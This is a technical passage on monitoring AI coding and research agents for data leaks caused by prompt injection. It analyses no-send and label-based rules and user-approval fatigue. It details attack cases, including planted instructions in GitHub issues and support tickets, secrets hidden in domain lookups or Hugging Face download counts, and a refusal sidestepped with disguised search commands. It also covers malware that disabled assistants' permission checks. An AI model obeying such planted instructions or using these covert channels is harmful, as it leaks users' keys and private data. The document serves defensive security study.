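| Read private repository A, then write a summary in private repository B | blocked | allowed | blocked |
| Read a private repository, then email someone outside | blocked | blocked | allowed |

Many programmers use a coding agent for the first task. The strict no-send rule makes the agent nearly useless for it, since the agent could read private code but never propose a change. The one-repository rule allows the task, because the pull request goes back to the repository the code came from.

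The one-repository rule fails on the last task. Invariant Labs' example covers only actions on repositories, so an attacker who can write in the private repository's issues could plant an instruction there and have the agent email out the code. A developer could combine the two rules by limiting each session's GitHub calls to one repository and blocking emails and web requests after a private read. The agent could still fix private code and propose the change.

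Invariant Labs' rule blocks the second and third tasks, although both are legitimate. Programmers often look up how another project solved a problem. The company nevertheless claims that the rule preserves full functionality within authorized boundaries. It also promotes the software that enforces the rule. DevClass doesn't consider such tools a complete fix.

A developer can also restrict the agent before it starts by giving it an access token that covers only the repositories it needs. An agent with access only to the Pac-Man game could have read the attacker's issue and found nothing private to leak. GitHub's Agentic Workflows, a feature that runs agents automatically when something happens in a repository, has a similar setting that can limit an agent to named repositories or to public ones, but GitHub's documentation gives the default as "all". A fixed list doesn't require a monitor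 that remembers what the agent has read, but someone has to know in advance which repositories the task will require.

### Labels by destination

The looser no-send rule let the agent copy a summary from private repository A to private repository B. That may be a leak, because people who can open B may not be allowed to see A, and the label "private" doesn't record who is allowed to see the data.

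GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* sets out a more exact scheme. The agent and each destination carry a secrecy label, which is a set of tags naming the private repositories that data may come from. The agent may write to a destination only if the destination's label includes every tag in the agent's:

S(agent) ⊆ S(destination)

An agent with the label {A} may write to repository A, whose label is also {A}, but not to repository B, whose label is {B}, or to a public issue, whose label is the empty set. An agent with the label {A, B} may write to neither repository, because people who can read one might lack access to the other.

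Under GitHub Next's rules, the agent's label must contain the tag A before the agent can read from A. An agent with permission to read a private repository therefore can't post in public, even if it hasn't read anything yet. The order of reading and posting doesn't matter, much as it didn't for a chatbot that starts with saved memories in its context. The prototype in Copilot CLI instead updates the label each time a tool returns a result, so the agent can post in public until it reads something private.

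That makes the prototype closer to the no-send rule, but its policy is narrower. According to Microsoft, it blocks a public post only if the agent has also read untrusted content, and it lets work that involves only private repositories continue. The labels from GitHub's server don't distinguish between private repositories, so the policy would allow the copy from A to B.

GitHub Next acknowledged that Agentic Workflows tracked secrecy labels but did not yet use them to prevent leaks. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) reports that Noma Security disclosed a leak of this kind in July 2026, in which an issue in a public repository led a workflow to post a private README as a public comment.

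### A support ticket as the way out

In the second demonstration, researchers at General Analysis showed in 2025 how an agent could leak a database through the Supabase MCP server. Supabase provides databases for application developers. The agent never contacted anything outside the victim's database.

Weights & Biases' *Defending against MCP prompt injection attacks* describes an example customer-support system in which customers could see their own tickets and support staff could see the tickets assigned to them. The same database held a table of access tokens for other services, which neither group could open. The database enforced these limits through row-level security, a feature that controls which rows of a table each user can read. But the developer's AI assistant, in the code editor Cursor, used a credential that bypassed row-level security and gave it access to the whole database.

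1. The attacker, posing as an ordinary customer, writes a support message containing an instruction for the assistant.
2. The developer asks the assistant to go through recent tickets, and it reads the message.
3. The assistant reads the table of access tokens.
4. The assistant writes the tokens into the same ticket as a new message.
5. The attacker opens the ticket and copies the tokens.

The attacker could then delete the message, according to Tansive's *Runtime Defense Against Prompt Injection in Supabase MCP*. The case was a demonstration, although *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of MCP security, lists it as an incident. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) says no customer had reported a leak through MCP.

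Step 4 is the send, although it only adds a row to a table. Under the narrow reading it gets no label, because a database query tool is meant to store and fetch data, so the tokens leak. Under the wide reading it counts as a send because the attacker can see the ticket, so the monitor blocks it.

Different tools could change the verdict. Weights & Biases rebuilt the system with a separate tool for posting a message to a ticket. That tool would be a send under the narrow reading, since its purpose is to transmit a message to a customer. But adding it doesn't help if a more general tool can do the same job. The rebuilt query tool can also add rows to the messages table, so the attacker could have the assistant use that instead.

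### Labels by query

A single query tool can read the tickets, read the tokens and write the reply. One label for the tool can't distinguish these steps, so a monitor has to examine each query. Tansive, an open-source system for running agents, does this, for example, with a script that works out which operation a query performs and on which tables, then checks both against a list for the user's role. Support engineers can read and write only the ticket tables. Application developers can use everything except the token table. Operations engineers can open the token table but can't read customers' messages, where an attacker could plant an instruction. When Tansive's developer replayed the attack in the application developer's role, the script rejected the query for the tokens.

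These limits apply from the start of a session. The no-send rule could use the same script more flexibly, by labeling a query on the token table as a read and a write to any table that customers can see as a send. A developer's assistant could then answer several tickets before looking up a token, but it couldn't answer another ticket in that session. The row-level security settings would help with labeling because they specify which rows a customer can read.

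The tickets are harder to label. They contain customers' private messages, but if reading one counts as reading a secret, the assistant can never write a reply. If it doesn't count, an attacker could have the assistant copy another customer's messages into the attacker's ticket, and the monitor would allow it. Avoiding both problems requires a separate label for each customer, much like the lists of permitted readers proposed for company documents.

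A single query can also copy rows from one table into another. The tokens would then go from the token table to the ticket without entering the model's context, so this would not count as a read even under the wide reading. The monitor has to label the query by the tables it uses, and it must apply the formula instead of Schneider's original automaton because the query is both a read and a send.

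*Systematization of Knowledge* suggests looking for unusual behavior, since no normal support task would involve the token table. An alert on a query to that table could come before any data leaked. But like the no-send rule, this depends on someone knowing what the table is for. It also wouldn't protect a secret that the assistant often reads for legitimate reasons.

Supabase's read-only mode, which prevents all write queries, would have stopped step 4 without needing a record of earlier events, but the assistant could then no longer answer tickets or change the database. Supabase still regards prompt injection as the main concern in this mode, because the model may reveal private data in its output. The company had also tried wrapping query results in warnings that told the model not to follow instructions inside them. In tests that included weaker models, these warnings reduced the risk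 but did not eliminate it.

Supabase's main advice is never to connect an agent to a live database with real customer data. An agent that works on a copy with invented data has no real secret to read, so the order of its calls doesn't matter. The company concedes that many people who build applications alone with AI tools have only the live database.

### Would a scan for secrets catch a salary?

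GitHub responded to leaks of this kind by checking the content of a call instead of the events before it. In August 2025 it announced that its remote MCP server, the version that GitHub hosts, had begun scanning the inputs of all tool calls involving public repositories for secrets. The server blocks a call if it finds one, though most users can override the block. The protection now also covers private repositories whose owners pay for GitHub's Advanced Security product.

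"Secrets" here means tokens, keys and credentials, according to GitHub's documentation. A salary, a plan to move abroad and the name of a private repository don't count. According to the announcement, the feature won't stop leaks of other data, so it would have let through the pull request from the Invariant Labs demonstration unless the agent had included a credential.

Scanning suits credentials because many services issue keys in a recognizable format. A salary is just a number, and nothing in the pull request shows that it came from a private file. The no-send rule instead checks whether the agent read something private earlier in the session. It would therefore also block a key that the agent had first rewritten in Base64, as in ShadowLeak, which a scanner that looked only for the usual format would miss.

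Unlike the no-send rule, the scan can catch a password that reached the agent through a source nobody had labeled secret. It also lets an agent read private code and then open an ordinary public pull request. A developer could reasonably use the scan alongside the rule to cover reads that the labels miss.

GitHub's scan looks for tokens like those in the Supabase demonstration, but it covers only calls to GitHub's server, and the assistant wrote the tokens to a customer database. To catch that attack, a similar check would have to run in Supabase's server or in a monitor that receives the calls to every server.

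In May 2026, GitHub made generally available a related tool that lets a coding agent scan its changes for exposed credentials before saving them to a repository (GitHub, 2026). The scan runs when the user asks for it. It can catch a key that a programmer left in the code by accident, but an attacker can leave the scan out of the instructions they give the agent.

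## What if the leak runs through a shell command or outside the agent's trace?

The GitHub and Supabase servers offer tools for fairly narrow tasks, such as opening a pull request or querying a database. Most coding agents also have a shell tool, which runs any command a programmer could type. A single command can read a file, send a message or start a program that does both, and the trace records only the command and what it prints.

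### A secret inside a domain name

In 2025, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had separate tools for reading files, searching them and running shell commands. It read files in the user's project without asking permission, but asked before running a shell command unless the command was on a built-in list of safe ones. Embrace The Red's *Claude Code* describes how Rehberger found this list in the product's code and asked Claude which entries an attacker could misuse. Claude identified four network commands.

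All four can look up domain names. A lookup sends a query that normally ends at a server chosen by the domain's owner. The owner can log the full name, including any text in front of the domain, so a lookup can leak an access key placed there.

In Rehberger's demonstration, a user asks Claude Code to analyze a source file that contains an instruction for the agent. Claude Code then takes two actions without asking for approval.

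| Event | Tool | Narrow reading | Wide reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Claude extracts an access key from a local settings file | shell | no label | read |
| 2. Claude runs a network command on a domain name that begins with the key | shell | no label | send |

Claude refused when the instruction openly asked for the settings file, so Rehberger used text-search commands that hid the purpose. It also refused to contact domains known for security testing, but accepted an ordinary one. Rehberger reported the flaw on 26 May 2025 and suggested removing the four commands from the list. Anthropic fixed it by 6 June. The public advisory, OSV's *GHSA-x5gv-jw7f-j6xj* (2025), attributes the flaw to an overly broad list of safe commands and rates it 7.1 out of 10.

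The narrow reading misses the leak because both events call the same tool, whose stated purpose is to run commands. Even if reading the source file had already moved the automaton to "secret read", the narrow reading would still miss the leak because event 2 has no "send" label.

Labeling the whole shell tool as both a read and a send would be too strict. Every shell call would then violate the formula by itself, so the agent could not even list a folder. The wide reading stops the leak at event 2 without blocking every shell call, but only if the monitor can detect from the command that it will look up a name.

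### What the text of a command reveals

The four commands don't change the user's files, which may be why they were on the safe list. But a command that changes no files can still send data, and so can an MCP tool correctly marked "read-only".

Anthropic's current documentation for Claude Code shows how much a monitor has to work out. The program splits a compound command into parts and checks each one. It strips certain wrappers, such as one that sets a time limit, to find the command inside. It normally runs a built-in set of read-only commands without a prompt, but some of them need exceptions. On Windows, a command that names a file on another machine can send the user's Windows credentials to that machine, even though it appears only to read. A command that lists running programs can print their environment variables, which are settings that often include access keys, so it can read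 a secret without opening a file. Claude Code asks for permission in both cases.

Matching the text of a command is unreliable even when the programmer knows what to look for. Anthropic's example is a permission rule meant to limit a download command to GitHub addresses. The rule fails to match if the command puts an option before the address, uses a different protocol, stores the address in a variable or uses a short link that redirects to GitHub. These failures only cause extra prompts, because the rule grants permission. Failures are more serious when a rule forbids a command, because the same program can still run under another form of its name. Anthropic warns that such a rule is not a security boundary.

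Some commands also run code that does not appear in their text. The command for running a project's tests looks the same whatever the tests do. A hijacked agent could edit a test so that it opens the settings file and uploads the key, then run the tests. Course slides from UT Austin make the general point that rules on tool calls do not govern the processes those calls start.

A cautious monitor could treat every command it cannot analyze as both a read and a send. Claude Code does something similar when it asks the user about commands it cannot fully parse. But a monitor this cautious would block the agent from running tests, which is a large part of a coding agent's job.

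Watching what the processes do would be better. A program normally has to ask the operating system to open a file or connect to a network, and Schneider points out that a monitor can intercept such requests with little overhead. Such a monitor would catch the edited test when it tried to upload the key, whatever the command looked like. Anthropic likewise recommends running commands in a sandbox, a restricted environment, when limits on files and networks must hold regardless of the command's text.

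A monitor at this level still needs at least one exception. Claude Code sends the model's context to a remote server to get its next step, so blocking all network traffic after the agent reads a secret would stop the agent from working.

### One command that reads and sends

The attacker can read and send a secret in a single shell call, because a shell can run one command inside another and insert its output. For example, one call can extract a key and look up a domain name containing it. The key can reach the network without entering the model's context, so the monitor must label the command by the file it opens, as it would label a database query by the tables it reads.

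If the monitor correctly labels this call as both a read of a secret and a send, it is the only kind of event on which Schneider's automaton and the formula G(readSecret → G ¬send) differ.

| State before the event | Event | Automaton as drawn | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| no secret read | read only | accepts, moves to "secret read" | allows |
| no secret read | send only | accepts, stays | allows |
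| no secret read | read and send | accepts, moves to "secret read" | forbids |
| secret read | read and send | rejects | forbids |

When the automaton follows its transition for a read, it doesn't check whether the same command also sends data. It would reject the command if the agent ran it again, but the attacker would already have the key.

The automaton as drawn therefore enforces a weaker formula,

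G(readSecret → X G ¬send)

where X means "from the next event on". To make the automaton match the stronger formula, one changes the condition on the arrow for reads from "read" to "read and not send". The combined event then has no arrow to follow, and the monitor rejects it.

The gap matters less in Schneider's original setting. Steps there can be as small as single memory accesses, so opening a file and sending a message are usually separate steps. A shell call combines many such steps into one event.

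Splitting the command into parts does not necessarily help. In the nested command, the network part comes first in the text, and the part that reads the file sits inside it. The shell runs the read first, but a monitor that takes the parts from left to right records a send followed by a read, which both formulas allow. A monitor that splits commands must therefore reconstruct the order of execution. Giving the whole call both labels avoids this problem. It occasionally blocks a harmless command that sends first and reads afterwards, but that seems a minor drawback.

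### An exception for a trusted site

A developer who finds the broad reading of the rule too strict might exempt some destinations. Claude Code's web-fetching tool had similar exemptions from its permission prompt, and one of them became a way to leak data.

Claude Code automatically approved fetching any page on huggingface.co, where anyone can publish AI models and other files. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), an attacker could publish files there and plant an instruction that made Claude Code fetch some of them. Hugging Face counts such fetches as downloads, so the attacker could read the leaked data from the download counts, without running a server or seeing any site's logs.

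For example, an attacker could create one repository for each binary digit of a secret. The agent downloads a file from a repository if the matching digit is 1 and skips it if the digit is 0. A 40-character key drawn from 64 possible characters has 240 binary digits, so 240 repositories would be enough. New repositories get few other visitors, so the attacker can read the digits from the download counts.

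None of the addresses contains any part of the key, so searching them for private text finds nothing, as in CamoLeak and ZombieAgent. Under the wide reading, the no-send rule would block the first fetch after Claude Code read the key. With an exception for Hugging Face, the rule would allow every fetch.

The flaw affected versions from 0.2.54 up to the fix in 2.1.163. The advisory appeared on 23 June 2026. Even a user's own restrictions on which tools Claude Code could use did not apply to the approved domain. MITRE's *Claude Code* (2026) classes the flaw as a covert storage channel, which passes information by changing a stored value that someone else can read. The record lists no known exploitation.

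A site should therefore be exempt only if no outsider can learn anything about the agent's requests to it, including how many there were. A company's internal documentation might qualify, but a public site with download counts doesn't, even if its owner is honest. The monitor must also identify the site correctly. CVELogic's *CVE-2026-24052* (2026) describes an earlier flaw in the same tool, which checked only whether an address began with a trusted name. An attacker could pass the check by registering a longer domain that began the same way.

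### A mail tool with a hidden recipient

Better labels and stricter exceptions help only if the monitor can detect the send. In September 2025 the security company Koi reported that postmark-mcp, an MCP server for sending email, secretly copied outgoing mail to its developer. The developer had taken the code of an official server from Postmark, an email service, and published it under the same name on npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. Version 1.0.16 added one line that blind-copied the developer on every email.

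This attack needs no planted instruction, and the model does nothing wrong. Suppose Dana asks an assistant to email an invoice to a customer. The assistant calls the mail tool with the customer's address and the text. After the call leaves the agent, the tool's server adds a hidden recipient, and the tool reports success. A monitor on the agent receives the tool's name, the customer's address, the text and the result, but not the hidden recipient's address.

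The no-send rule would still stop some of the theft. If the assistant had opened a private file to write the invoice, the monitor would block the email and its hidden copy. But Dana would probably exempt emails to known customers so that invoices could go out, and the thief would then receive a copy of each exempt email. Under the narrow reading, the rule would also allow any email whose contents Dana had typed into the chat, since no tool had read anything private.

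*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, separates actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. A monitor on the agent could neither prevent nor observe the blind copy. The copy probably traveled to Postmark in the same request as the real email, so a monitor that checked only network destinations would have found nothing unusual. The extra recipient would appear in the email logs, which Koi advises users to search.

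The scale of the theft is uncertain. Koi estimated that 3,000 to 15,000 emails were stolen a day, assuming that a fifth of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* gives about 1,643 downloads in total, and a download doesn't show that anyone used the package. Cybersecurity Help's *First malicious MCP server discovered stealing emails via rogue Postmark-MCP package* dates the package to 15 September and the malicious version to two days later, although Koi writes of tools that earn trust over months. The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi asked about it, but this didn't affect copies already installed.

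### Malware that used coding assistants

In the August 2025 attack on Nx, a popular tool for building software, criminals stole real credentials from many developers, and coding assistants played a small part. Strumpflohner explains in *S1ngularity* that the attackers stole the project's npm publishing token through a flaw in its GitHub automation and used it to publish malicious versions of Nx. npm removed them about four hours later.

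Each malicious version contained a script that ran automatically on installation and looked for the command-line assistants Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q. The script turned off the permission checks of any it found when starting them. It then prompted them to search the computer for sensitive files, such as cryptocurrency wallets and settings files, and to write a list of their locations. Snyk's *Weaponizing AI Coding Agents for Malware in the Nx Malicious Package* (2025) reproduces the code that carried out the remaining steps.

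| Event | Who does it | In the assistant's trace? |
|---|---|---|
| Collect environment variables and login tokens | the script | no |
| Search for sensitive files and list their locations | the assistant | yes |
| Read the listed files | the script | no |
| Publish everything in a new public GitHub repository | the script | no |

A monitor on the assistant would have received the request, the search and the list. Several versions of the request told the assistant not to open the files, so under the narrow reading an assistant that obeyed read no secret. The wide reading might count the file locations as private. The rule fails under both readings because the assistant never sends anything. The script publishes the data through the victim's own GitHub account.

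In the GitHub attack that Invariant Labs demonstrated, the agent itself wrote to the public repository, so a monitor could block the call. In the s1ngularity attack, stopping the assistant would not have prevented most of the theft. *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, by the cloud-security company Wiz, reports that more than 1,700 users had secrets published. The assistants helped to leak about 20,000 files, but Wiz found fewer than 100 distinct working secrets in them, compared with more than 2,000 verified secrets in the whole leak. Wiz's *The emerging use of malware invoking AI* argues that the attackers could have written ordinary search code in advance, and that it would have worked better.

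The assistants often failed to cooperate. The script targeted an assistant on 366 systems, but only 95 of them produced the list, according to GitGuardian (2025), a company that searches for leaked credentials. Wiz reports that Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests, and that Gemini's default limit to its working folder blocked almost a quarter of its searches. That limit doesn't depend on the order of events, and it took effect before the assistant had found anything to leak.

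Monitoring the whole computer could have detected more. *s1ngularity* (Kurmi, 2025) describes a test in which StepSecurity ran a malicious version under its monitoring product. The product recorded the script using GitHub's command-line program to request the user's token, and flagged the calls to GitHub as abnormal for an installation. A simple list of trusted sites would probably have let those calls through, since developers use GitHub all the time.

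The no-send rule could also work at this level, with the install script as the monitored program. But a program receives environment variables when it starts, without opening a file, so the automaton would have to begin in the "secret read" state. That amounts to running install scripts without network access. Snyk recommends the simpler precaution of disabling these scripts by default.

Even a monitor on the whole computer could not have detected the second stage of the attack, in which the attackers used the stolen GitHub tokens to make private repositories public. They connected to GitHub directly, without going through the victims' computers or assistants. Wiz counted more than 6,700 repositories exposed this way, from at least 480 accounts.

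## How much ordinary work would the rule have blocked?

People connect an agent to their mail or code so that it can use what it finds there, which often means sending something. In three of the attacked products, a task users could reasonably want has the same labeled events in the same order as the leak.

| Product | Wanted sequence | Harmful sequence | Narrow reading | Wide reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
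| Deep Research | read the mailbox, open a page about a supplier | read the mailbox, open the attacker's page | allows both | blocks both |
| Coding agent with GitHub's server | read a private repository, publish a fix from it in a public one | read a private repository, publish the user's salary in a public one | blocks both | blocks both |
| Slack AI | retrieve private messages, reply with a link to a login page | retrieve private messages, reply with a link that contains the key | allows both | blocks both |

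An event-order rule has to treat the two sequences in each row alike.

Deep Research would lose the most, because under the wide reading it could not open any web pages after reading the mailbox. The victim in Radware's demonstration had asked it to check every source that could help. The agent can sometimes avoid the problem by doing the web research first. If Dana wants to compare market prices with a quote in the mailbox, the agent can look up the prices and then open the mail. But if it needs to look up a supplier whose name appears only in the mail, it has to read the mail first, and the rule then blocks the lookup.

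The user in the GitHub attack asked the agent only to look at the open issues in a public repository. That requires no private read, so the rule would have blocked nothing the user wanted. The rule would, however, hinder a programmer who develops a fix in private and asks the agent to publish it. A monitor that tracked information flow would flag this too, because private code reaches the public. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that agents may legitimately need to release selected sensitive information.

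The rule would block less of Slack AI's ordinary work. The developer who asked for a stored key needed only the text of the key and a citation of the message that held it. The rule would allow both if links within Slack don't count as sends. Reddy and Gujral's example of an everyday Copilot request, a summary of recent emails, also rarely needs an outside link.

### How the cost grows with the task

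The rule blocks every send after the agent first reads a secret, so the amount of work it blocks depends on how early that read happens. Suppose an agent makes m calls in random order and b of them read secrets. On average, b(m + 1)/(b + 1) calls fall at or after the first such read. In a task of 20 calls, that is 10.5 calls if one reads a secret and 16.8 if four do. The rule blocks only the sends among them. In practice, agents usually gather information first and act on it afterwards, so most sends come after the first secret read and would be blocked.

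A developer can reduce the amount of work the rule blocks by dividing tasks among several agents. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated such teams without running a language model. An agent became "sensitive" when it called a sensitive tool or received text from a sensitive agent, and it stayed that way. Larger teams had a smaller share of sensitive calls, though in the best-connected teams the number of links to monitor grew with the square of the number of agents. Giving all the sensitive tools to a few agents also reduced the share of sensitive calls. With five working agents and four of 20 calls going to sensitive tools, routing messages through a central agent raised that share by about five percentage points compared with direct links.

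Every arrangement still blocked some ordinary work. Dana could have one agent read the mail and another browse the web, but the mail agent couldn't tell the browsing agent which supplier to look up. Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need a way to lower the label on data when releasing it is acceptable.

### A replay of recorded runs

The simulation doesn't show how many real tasks the rule would interrupt. The closest measurement comes from Kekatos and colleagues, who replayed AgentDojo's recorded runs through MonPoly, a program that checks logs against temporal-logic formulas. Their main results use runs of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The agent faced a planted instruction in 6,680 of these runs, and the other 123 were benign.

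They wrote five rules, each of which requires approval before one kind of risky action: deleting things, turning off protections, moving money, exporting data, and changing settings or controlling devices. In simplified form, the rule for exports is

G(export → O approved)

which allows an export only if an approval came before it.

At least one rule fired in 1,354 of the 1,931 successful attacks (70.1%) and in 36 of the 123 benign runs (29.3%). Because there were so few benign runs, the second figure has a wide 95% confidence interval, from 22.0% to 37.8%. The results varied widely between AgentDojo's four settings.

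| Setting | Successful attacks flagged | Benign runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 97.4% | 79.2% |
| Slack | 63.9% | 15.4% |
| Office work | 62.9% | 21.7% |
| Travel | 16.5% | 11.1% |

Across 22 models, the rules flagged 16.7% to 34.8% of benign runs and 48.4% to 91.7% of successful attacks. In banking, users and attackers both want to move money, so the rules flagged most runs of both kinds. The travel runs contain few payments or exports, so the rules flagged few of either kind.

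In 52.4% of the successful attacks, an alarm came before the final harmful call, with a median lead of one call. In another 17.7%, it came at that call, which is still early enough for a monitor that can block the call. No alarm came in the remaining 29.9%. The early alarms may overstate the benefit, because some could have been about a payment or message the user had requested.

Kekatos and colleagues also replayed STAC, a set of 483 attacks built from calls that look harmless one at a time. A rule fired on the last, harmful call in 71.8% of the attacks, but an alarm came before that call in only 11.8%. STAC has no benign runs, so this test doesn't measure how much ordinary work the rules would block.

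### Why the replay is only a proxy

None of the five rules tests whether a send follows a read. They don't really test order either, because AgentDojo's runs contain no approvals. "O approved" is therefore always false, and the export rule reduces to

G ¬export

A list of risky tool names would give the same verdicts, as Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge.

When an agent starts with a secret in its context, the no-send rule amounts to the same kind of ban as the export rule. The no-send rule can only interrupt runs that contain a send, so the export figures give a rough upper limit on how much ordinary work it would block. The export rule alone fired in 10.6% of the benign runs and 27.9% of the successful attacks. If "send" means the calls that the export rule covers, the no-send rule would have interrupted at most about one benign run in ten. The limit would be higher under the wide reading,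 which also counts page visits, or if the labels covered the exporting tools that the keywords missed.

An agent that triggers an alarm might still be able to finish the task another way, but Kekatos and colleagues never reran one to check. Whether an agent can finish also depends on how the monitor responds. When Elkoussy and Perez ended a run after repeated violations, four of the seven models followed their procedures worse than under either of the other settings tested, because they had no chance to recover. Refusing only the offending call and letting the agent continue should disrupt less work.

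*SPA* measured completed tasks instead of alarms. With information-flow checks turned on, the agent completed 29.0% of AgentDojo tasks, down from 53.0%. Most of the rejections came from checks that kept untrusted text out of important calls, so this figure, too, is of little use for estimating how much work a rule protecting secrets would block.

Order rules can be much more selective when someone writes them for a particular job. *VIGIL* (2026) enforces rules taken from the written instructions for individual agent skills. In its main test it caught 69 of 72 violations and raised false alarms in 8 of 80 benign runs. One false alarm came from a rule meant to limit bulk changes to a calendar. The model that translated the rule into a formula left out the word "bulk", so the monitor flagged the agent for moving a single appointment.

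### Checking where a value came from

Kekatos and colleagues got better results when a rule used more of the trace. They describe two banking runs with the same three calls, in which the agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In the wanted run, the inbox contains a supplier's invoice, and the money goes to an account that appears in the past transactions. In the harmful run, the money goes to an account that appears only in the text of an email. A rule can separate the two by asking whether the payee is known:

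G(transfer(p) → O knownPayee(p))

Here p is an account, and knownPayee(p) is true of an event that lists p as the sender or recipient of an earlier payment.

Compared with flagging every transfer, this rule cut the share of benign banking runs flagged from 44.0% to 24.0%, but it also cut detection of successful attacks from 79.2% to 70.0%. A similar rule for email required the recipient to have appeared in a contact field. In office work, it cut the share of benign runs flagged from 15.2% to 10.9% and detection of successful attacks from 42.5% to 39.2%.

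The email check could serve as an exception to the no-send rule. After reading the tax file, Dana's assistant could still tell a colleague that lunch is at one. But an attacker could exploit the exception by forging a record. Kekatos and colleagues added one line to each flagged run, naming the attacker's account or address in the format of a genuine record. The naive check then accepted the attacker in 94% of the flagged banking runs and 99% of the flagged email runs. Mentioning the same account or address in ordinary prose had no effect.

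Their repair accepts a value only if it arrived in response to a lookup the agent made. The planted line did not answer a lookup, so the repaired check rejected it every time. Detection and benign alarms on the original runs did not change. The repair doesn't help if the attacker controls the tool that answers the lookup.

The stranger who emails Dana may not need to forge anything. The email check accepts addresses from sender fields, and reading the inbox probably counts as a lookup, so the stranger could plant an instruction to send the figures to the address the email came from. Kekatos and colleagues also propose trusting only contacts that predate the session, but the recordings lack the information to test this.

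### Asking the user instead of blocking

The monitor could also ask the user about each send that the rule forbids:

G(send → (¬O readSecret ∨ approved))

The sign ∨ means "or", and "approved" is true if the user has confirmed this particular send. The programmer could then publish the private fix, and the Deep Research user could get a report that draws on the web. *Bounded Agents* (2026) tested different restrictions, with simulated approval for some of the denied actions, but performance on AgentDojo tasks still fell by 8.6 percentage points.

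Real users are less reliable than simulated ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission prompts. Most of these prompts are probably for safe commands, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

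The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing the prompts with an automatic classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, a fall from 17% to 5% within the same experiment is hard to explain except by habit or fatigue.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people from outside the software industry. The prompts described each action in plain language. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those that went beyond the assigned task. Others could set standing rules in advance, but they chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules. They then approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions they were asked about, including 17 of 23 requests to read private messages. These actions came from an overeager assistant rather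 than someone trying to steal data, and some may have seemed helpful.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), who interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*, advise against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences, because they may reflect fatigue. That is a reason not to turn them into a permanent exception, even though doing so would reduce the number of prompts. Users often make such exceptions themselves. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them the user had let the agent act without prompts, and in 31 the prompt hadn't made clear what the command would do.

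The no-send rule would produce frequent, uninformative prompts. Under the wide reading, a Deep Research user would get one for every page the agent opened after reading the mailbox. The monitor could report that the agent had read something private, but not whether the web address revealed any of it. Most users would have learned little from the addresses in ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent.

Asking users to approve a whole plan, instead of each action, might work better. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A Deep Research user could approve a list of sites before the agent opened the mailbox, and the monitor could then refuse every other site without asking. The attacker's email couldn't influence the list, because the agent wouldn't have read the email yet. But the agent couldn't follow a lead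 from the mail to a site that wasn't on the list, and the list would have to leave out any site where outsiders can observe visits, as they could with Hugging Face's download counts.

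## Would a rule triggered by untrusted content have done better?

The no-send rule takes effect when an agent reads something private. For an indirect prompt injection to work, the model must also read text that the attacker wrote, and a monitor could respond to that event instead. Once the agent had read content that an outsider could have written, the monitor would allow a send only with fresh confirmation from the user:

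G(readUntrusted → X G(send → approved))

Here "approved" is true if the user has confirmed this particular send, and X makes the restriction start at the next event. That delay was a flaw in the secret-based rule, because one shell command can both read a key and send it. The delay is harmless when the agent opens a web page, which counts as both a send and an untrusted read. The request leaves before the page's text arrives, so the text can't influence the request.

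"Outsider" has to mean anyone who isn't entitled to the data. The attacker in the Slack AI demonstration had an account in the victim's workspace, so a label that covered only content from people outside the company would have missed the planted message.

### Why the trigger matters

The secret-based rule applies once the agent has read something it could leak, while the untrusted-content rule applies once it has read something that could let someone else steer it. If Dana's assistant opens the tax file and then tells a colleague that lunch is at one, the untrusted-content rule doesn't apply, because the assistant has read nothing from a stranger. If it had read the morning's mail first, Dana would be asked to approve the message.

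Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, supports this choice of trigger with a computer-checked proof about agents that fix a plan from the user's request before they read anything untrusted. Dongol compares such an agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same monitor but never obeys instructions in untrusted content. The agent is "relatively secure" if every leak possible with it is also possible with the reference agent. For example, an assistant that sends the user's calendar to anyone who requests a meeting can pass this test even if an injection makes it send the calendar, because the attacker could have obtained the calendar with a genuine request.

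The theorem applies if the monitor responds to the first untrusted read by permanently withdrawing every tool that an injection could call. This is the new rule without the option of confirmation. Dongol assumes that each injection makes a single call and that the model follows injections on a schedule fixed in advance. Showing the user a reply must also have no effect that the attacker can observe, such as loading an image, so the theorem covers a chat application only if the monitor controls what the application displays.

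Dongol also shows what happens when the restriction starts too late. Suppose an agent reads an attacker's email and then a secret. If the restriction starts after both reads, an injected call can send the secret before the restriction applies. If it starts between the two reads, an injected call can first send anything that was in the agent's context from the start. The no-send rule also allows this second leak whenever its labels miss a secret that was already in the context.

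### The two rules on three attacks

Under the wide reading, both rules restrict the send in EchoLeak, ShadowLeak and the GitHub attack, but different events can trigger them.

| Attack | Trigger for the secret-based rule | Trigger for the untrusted-content rule | Send that both restrict |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | names preloaded into Copilot, or the private files it retrieves | the attacker's email, retrieved with those files | the image in the answer |
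| ShadowLeak | reading the mailbox | reading the mailbox | opening the attacker's page |
| GitHub | reading a private repository | reading issues in the public repository | writing to the public repository |

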